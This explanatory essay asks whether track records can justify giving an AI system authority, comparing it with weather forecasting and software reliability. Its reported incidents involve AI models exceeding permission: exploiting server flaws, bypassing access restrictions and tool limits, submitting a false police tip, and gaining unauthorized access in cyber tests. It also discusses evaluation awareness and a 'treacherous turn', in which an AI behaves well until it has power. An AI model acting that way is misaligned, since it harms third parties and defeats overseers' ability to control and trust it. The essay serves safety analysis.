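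Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a forecaster can predict people's behaviour well either by learning how they behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering requires enough influence over them. A weather service has no influence over the rain, so its good record must come from learning how the weather behaves. A very influential AI system's good record could come from either learning or steering, and the more authority people gave the system, the harder it would be to tell which.

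Better scoring rules help only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper score, an expert sometimes scores best by publishing a forecast she expects to be wrong. For events with two outcomes, if the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome, they can design a score that makes her best forecast as close to honest as they like. They prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

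In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested a more radical remedy, scoring only forecasts that nobody acts on. For example, a random draw might seal one forecast in ten before anyone reads it. Only the sealed forecasts are scored, so the system cannot improve its score by influencing readers.

The newspaper would lose a tenth of its forecasts, and a region that relied on such a system would be without it at random times, perhaps during a flood. The sealed forecasts also give the chance of a bank run if nobody hears the forecast. If that chance were 20%, publishing the forecast would lower it to about 16% under the formula above. The gap is small here but could be large where people react strongly, which is where the remedy is most needed. The method also assumes that the system makes its forecasts only to score well, and not to influence readers for any other reason.

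### Keeping the measurements out of reach

A weather model cannot tamper with a rain gauge, but an AI system that acts on the internet might be able to change the records people use to judge it. For example, if a region judged its water system by how many households reported a shortage, the system could reduce that number by supplying more water or by making the report form harder to find.

Even a less capable system's actions can go unnoticed for some time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how the company's Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools.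 Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no one forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

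Claude did not tamper with a score here, and Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The case matters for track records because the false tip came to light late. Anyone who had compiled a record of the model's actions in August would have unknowingly left it out, whereas people caught in a downpour that a weather service missed know about the error the same day.

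Independent auditors are the obvious safeguard, and even preparing to share records with them can reveal things a developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, it found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

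That second search also shows how hard auditing is at this scale. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to read, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. A model checking transcripts from related models may share their blind spots. If a delegate were more capable than any auditor, people would have to rely even more on other AI systems, and they would need to establish that those systems were reliable too.

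Audits can also do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

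The institute no longer tests models this way as standard, and Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. These precautions make sense, but they make the tests less like real use. A system that behaves well without the internet may behave differently with it. Weather services do not face this dilemma, because a forecast takes no actions and they can score it in real conditions.

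A region could at least have an agency with no connection to the delegate take some of the measurements. Reading the reservoir's water level from a painted scale costs little. Checking independently whether every household had clean water, or whether a contractor had done the work it charged for, would cost much more.

### When people disagree about success

FitzRoy's critics argued about whether one gale at Whitby should confirm a warning for the whole coast, but they agreed that he had forecast a gale. With a policy, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it worked.

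Suppose one plan for the reservoir would mean ten days of water rationing in the town and a harvest of 30,000 tonnes, and another would mean no rationing and a harvest of 15,000 tonnes. If a day of rationing is as bad as losing 1,000 tonnes of grain, the first plan is better, scoring 30 − 10 = 20 against 15. If a day of rationing is as bad as losing 2,000 tonnes, the first plan scores 10 and the second is better. The farmers and the townspeople cannot find out which weight is right by measuring anything.

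They could settle the weights before the delegate acts. Hanson has proposed a similar system for governments, in which citizens would vote on what counts as success and betting markets would predict which policies would achieve it. Agreeing beforehand stops people from changing the test once they know the result, as British officials did when they began counting strong winds as successes for gale warnings. The shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer offer their adviser also need an agreed measure, since otherwise nobody would know how much a share should pay.

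But any list of criteria leaves things out. For years the American rain scores counted a hundredth of an inch the same as six inches. This did limited harm because the scoring had no effect on the rain. A capable delegate judged on rationing and harvests might find a plan that does well on both by drying out a marsh that nobody thought to include in the list. The better the delegate is at finding plans, the more such omissions matter. The council could add the marsh the following year, but the marsh might not recover. And if the council could revise the list at any time, the delegate's supporters and opponents could reopen every result.

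Agreement can also be partial. If the townspeople outvote the farmers, the delegate may build an excellent record by a standard the farmers never accepted. That record would be good evidence of what the delegate can do, but it would give the farmers little reason to want the delegate in charge.

### Keeping the decision

The market traders did not need to agree, because each could set her own threshold for hiring a cover. A delegate that decides for everybody has to either choose a single threshold or learn each person's costs and fears.

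One way to avoid this is to ask a very capable AI system only for forecasts and leave the decisions to people. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a system as an "oracle AI", which makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own. Officials could ask how much rationing and flooding to expect if they emptied the reservoir, and how much if they kept it full. This keeps much of what makes weather forecasts acceptable, because officials would still make the decision and could give residents reasons for it, even if they could not explain the forecasts.

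By keeping the decision, the region would give up some speed and perhaps some quality. People cannot review thousands of decisions an hour about pumps and valves, and forecasts for two plans won't reveal a better third plan that neither a person nor a machine has proposed. Officials would also still see the outcome of only the plan they follow, so they could check only one of the two forecasts. A system optimized for a good score would therefore have the same incentive to mislead them as the adviser had to rule out repairing the pipes.

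A system with its own preference between the plans has a further reason to mislead. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses an expert who cares which decision follows from her forecast. It proposes compensating her for what she loses if the decision goes against her, so that she has no reason to distort the forecast. A client might estimate a human consultant's loss from the consultant's contracts and investments, but would not know what losses to compensate for an AI system whose aims nobody fully understands.

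Officials can also lose control of a decision in practice, even if the law still leaves it to them. If a system's forecasts have favoured the right plan many times, overruling the system will look reckless, and an official who does so will be blamed if the summer goes badly. Novak and colleagues saw a milder version of this risk in weather forecasting, where people who seldom change the automated forecast may forget how to tell when they should. A council could guard against the risk by having its engineers plan for the reservoir without seeing the system's forecasts, and by sometimes following their plan. It would have to keep paying those engineers, and in some years their plan would probably turn out worse than one based on the system's forecasts.

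## Rare disasters, late feedback and behaviour that changes after testing

If a delegate lets a dam burst, it has clearly failed. But a region wants to know the risk of that before it gives the delegate control of the dam, and it will usually have to estimate the risk from a record that contains no burst dams.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose that every decision has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of getting through n decisions without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

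(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications. After 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 in 100.

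| Decisions without a disaster | Highest risk per decision that fits the record | Chance of this record if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | practically zero |

A delegate with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision has a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one. To show that its risk is below one in a million per decision, it would need to make about three million decisions without a disaster.

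A system that made a thousand decisions an hour about pumps and valves would reach three million in about four months, but nearly all of them would be routine. The decision to empty the main reservoir might come up once a year. The decisions would also not be independent. Three million valve adjustments in one mild summer would be little evidence of how the system would handle a drought, just as good scores on ordinary weather were little evidence of how the weather model trained without strong hurricanes would forecast one.

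### Software that nobody could test for long enough

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

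Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple rule for software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. To expect a billion hours with even odds, testers would have to watch a billion hours of perfect running, which is about 114,000 years.

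Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. One failure would also be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

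Developers can copy an AI system much more cheaply than an aircraft computer. Ten million copies would accumulate the same number of hours in about six weeks. But every copy would need realistic situations, and no region has ten million reservoirs. The copies would have to work in a simulation, and its realism would limit how reliable the result was.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

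A region might instead have two different AI systems check every decision. If each missed a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, and they failed independently, both would miss it only once in 100 million. But they would probably fail on many of the same cases. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is hard, and that each system gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. Each still fails once in 10,000 decisions, but both fail on the same decision once in 100,000, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments with separately written programs, in which a second version helped, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

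Some products are extremely reliable, and engineers sometimes have good reason to expect this in advance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has never happened, people should use everything they know about it instead of assuming they know nothing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, prior knowledge counts as extra hours of testing without failure. Someone who wants even odds that a product will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must already have knowledge equivalent to the other 999,000.

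When disasters are rare and severe, almost all confidence in a system comes from knowing how it works, for example that its design is simple or differs little from an older one that people trust. People have little such knowledge of an opaque delegate. A track record is therefore a poor substitute for understanding in these cases, although this is when people would most want reassurance.

### Each new version starts a new record

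Suppose a delegate makes 1,000 important decisions a day. It would need more than eight years to make three million. If the developer replaces it after six months, it will have made about 182,000, and even a perfect record would rule out only risks above about 1 in 61,000.

The region could give the new version some credit for the success of earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has worked every time in n attempts. Someone who started with no opinion of the method should put the chance of success next time at

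(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good versions, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not be good enough. The real chance is probably higher, because the formula treats the versions as alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Keeping the old version would give a longer record, but the region would keep its known faults. Repairing those faults can introduce worse ones, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repair except by running the repaired software for a long time. Small changes are safer than large ones, but an AI developer who wants a much more capable system may not be able to build it through small changes.

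People will also give a more capable version decisions that they would not have given the old one, as happened when engineers reused the navigation software from Ariane 4 in a faster rocket. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. In the same document, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A few incidents changed its estimate, which suggests that the earlier rating depended more on judgement than on a long record of decisions without incident.

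### Judging a delegate by its short-term forecasts

A rain forecaster making one forecast a day gets 3,650 results in ten years. If a delegate decides how much groundwater a region may pump, people may need 25 years to find out whether the wells run dry, and by then the delegate will be obsolete. An obvious shortcut is to have the delegate make many forecasts that can be checked within months, and use its score on those to estimate how well it foresees everything else.

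AI systems now do well on forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median.

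The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a weakness.

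A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by using new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

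Good Judgment's other main objection matters more for a delegate. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price for some questions, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found, after correcting for the number of comparisons, that none reliably beat the price it had been given. The 527 include the superforecasters, so this result doesn't show that the AI systems are worse than people. But a system that mostly repeats market prices will be much less useful for a reservoir that has no betting market.

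A council also needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely rationing is *if* it empties the reservoir. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the institute's new test will take a few months. Its researchers are also using the strategy game *Freeciv* because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes, which is impossible with a real reservoir.

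### From months to decades

Good evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce, partly because many old ones, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, were too vague to score. An exception is Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. Skill here is relative to the overall base rate:

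| Topic and forecasters | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.28 |

All four groups had some skill, which suggests that such forecasts have some value. But specialist knowledge helped only with forecasts about nuclear weapons, and errors about borders grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

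The evidence is thin, because there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The same study shows how a rare disaster could overturn a long record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No war broke out, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out within the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

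People who are accurate in the short term still disagree about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Once 38 of the questions had been settled, forecasters' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The short-term scores therefore could not be used to decide whose long-term estimates to believe. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for distant questions, but this can't be tested yet because nobody knows the answers for 2100.

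Those forecasters did poorly on AI itself. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year.

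A large set of long-range forecasts would provide less evidence than its size suggests. Rethink Priorities notes that forecasts over long periods share sources of error; the pandemic, for example, would have upset predictions made in 2015 on a range of subjects. A delegate with a thousand good forecasts from one quiet decade may therefore have passed only a few independent tests.

Skill at forecasting months ahead is some evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead if the same slow processes determine both outcomes, as with a falling water table. It is much weaker evidence if the long-term outcome depends on a war or a new technology.

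### Behaving well until it has power

The atmosphere does not behave differently because someone is measuring it, and a weather model has no aims that a good score could serve. A superintelligent delegate might have aims that conflict with what people want. If it understood that people would switch it off for acting on those aims, its best strategy would be to behave well until nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

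A clean record is no evidence against such a delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region thinks its delegate is equally likely to be sound or careless, and allows a 10% chance that it is waiting for power. A careless delegate causes a visible failure once in 1,000 decisions. The region then watches 10,000 decisions and sees no failures:

| The delegate is | Before the trial | Chance of a clean record | After the trial |
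|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 45% | 100% | 82% |
| Careless | 45% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| Waiting for power | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The trial is useful because it practically rules out carelessness. But the chance that the delegate is waiting to misbehave rises from 10% to 18%, since a waiting delegate passes as easily as a sound one. Another million clean decisions would leave that chance at 18%.

A critic could fairly say that 10% is far too high a starting figure. The delegate would need aims that its owners had failed to notice, enough knowledge of its situation to hide them, and good judgement about when to stop hiding them, since acting too early would give it away. These are reasonable grounds for a lower figure, but they come from ideas about how such systems work and how people train them, not from the record, which cannot supply the figure.

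### Can current models tell when people are testing them?

A system that behaves well only under test must be able to recognize a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, explains that it can mislead testers in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions are only simulated.

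Current models have at least some of this ability. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe at each model's best layer would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

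The probe result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Test questions often have a recognizable style, so the probe may have detected the style. Also, a difference inside the model does not necessarily affect its behaviour.

Models also mention tests in their own reasoning. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. According to a companion page, *Evaluation Awareness*, such comments were about 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased its refusals, not to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

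Testers can check whether their tests look artificial by comparing how often a model comments on being tested during tests and in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for a new model, except in tests where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. According to the report, however, a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

Testers can no longer assume that an AI model is unable to distinguish a test from real use, as they can with a weather model. This evidence does not show that any current model is behaving well only until it gains power.

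More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. A delegate that was waiting for power could behave well until it learned from its real work that people could no longer overrule it, and it could do this without ever spotting a test.

### Widening authority in steps

A region could start the delegate on decisions that cannot do much harm and give it more authority as its record grows. The rule of three shows how long each step should last. Suppose the region will accept an expected loss of at most £10 per decision. If the worst possible loss is L, it needs a risk below 10/L, and so a clean record of 3L/10 decisions:

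| Worst loss from one decision | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | 3,000 |
| £1 million | 300,000 |
| £100 million | 30 million |

The required record grows in proportion to the stakes, but decisions usually become rarer as the stakes rise. The region would soon have to use its experience of small decisions as evidence about large ones. That may be reasonable when the stakes rise in small steps, for the same reason that engineers prefer to change a trusted design a little at a time.

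Handing over authority in steps is still better than handing it all over at once, because ordinary faults will tend to appear while they do little harm, and so will an impatient delegate's bad intentions. A patient delegate with bad intentions would behave well at every step until people could no longer take its authority back. The region could refuse to take the step that makes the handover irreversible, but it would then have to keep the means and the skill to run the water supply itself.

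### Re-running the past

Instead of waiting, the region could ask the delegate what it would have done in past years. Butler and Finelli are pessimistic about measuring extreme reliability, but they allow an exception that seems to favour this approach: it can be measured if a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. At ten tests a second, a system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing. Decisions about a reservoir roughly fit this description.

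But the testers would need millions of different cases and the right answer to each. A century of records contains only 1,200 months and perhaps a handful of severe droughts. It also shows only what followed from the engineers' decisions, not what would have followed from the delegate's.

The delegate may also know how each drought ended, because it learned from the same history. Meteorologists' re-forecasts have a milder form of this weakness. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers claiming that AI beats superforecasters, because they used questions whose answers were already known and many reported that information had leaked. A system asked to manage the water supply of 1976 will also easily recognise that it is being tested.

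### Predicting the delegate, or looking inside it

People could also forecast the delegate's behaviour, as meteorologists forecast the weather, and record how often they are right. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did something like this for two small language models that write out their reasoning. They ran each model ten times on the same question to see how often it repeated its answer, and ran it again with parts of the question removed. Then they trained another model to predict these results from a single written-out answer.

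The trained forecaster predicted them more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text, with less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing. It gave no explanation for its predictions. Levy and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often does not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so a reader who takes it at face value can be misled.

This is a promising way to get warning of unreliable answers. But the forecaster learned from many examples of the behaviour it had to predict, and it predicted how a model would respond to the same question or a slightly altered one. Nobody has examples of a delegate seizing control of a water system. A forecaster trained on years of good behaviour would predict more good behaviour, whether the delegate was trustworthy or waiting for a chance to misbehave.

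Inspecting the delegate's internals could be more informative than watching its decisions, because a waiting delegate might differ internally from a sound one even while the two behave alike. Suppose a probe detects 90% of waiting delegates and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it raised no alarm in the region's case, the chance that the delegate was waiting would fall from 18% to about 2%. No number of clean decisions could lower it that far.

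It is hard to know that the probe detects 90%. Meteorologists can check a tornado warning system against thousands of tornadoes, but there are no known treacherous delegates to check the probe against. Researchers could train models to deceive and see whether the probe catches them, but those models may differ internally from one that began deceiving on its own. A very capable delegate might also learn what the probe detects.
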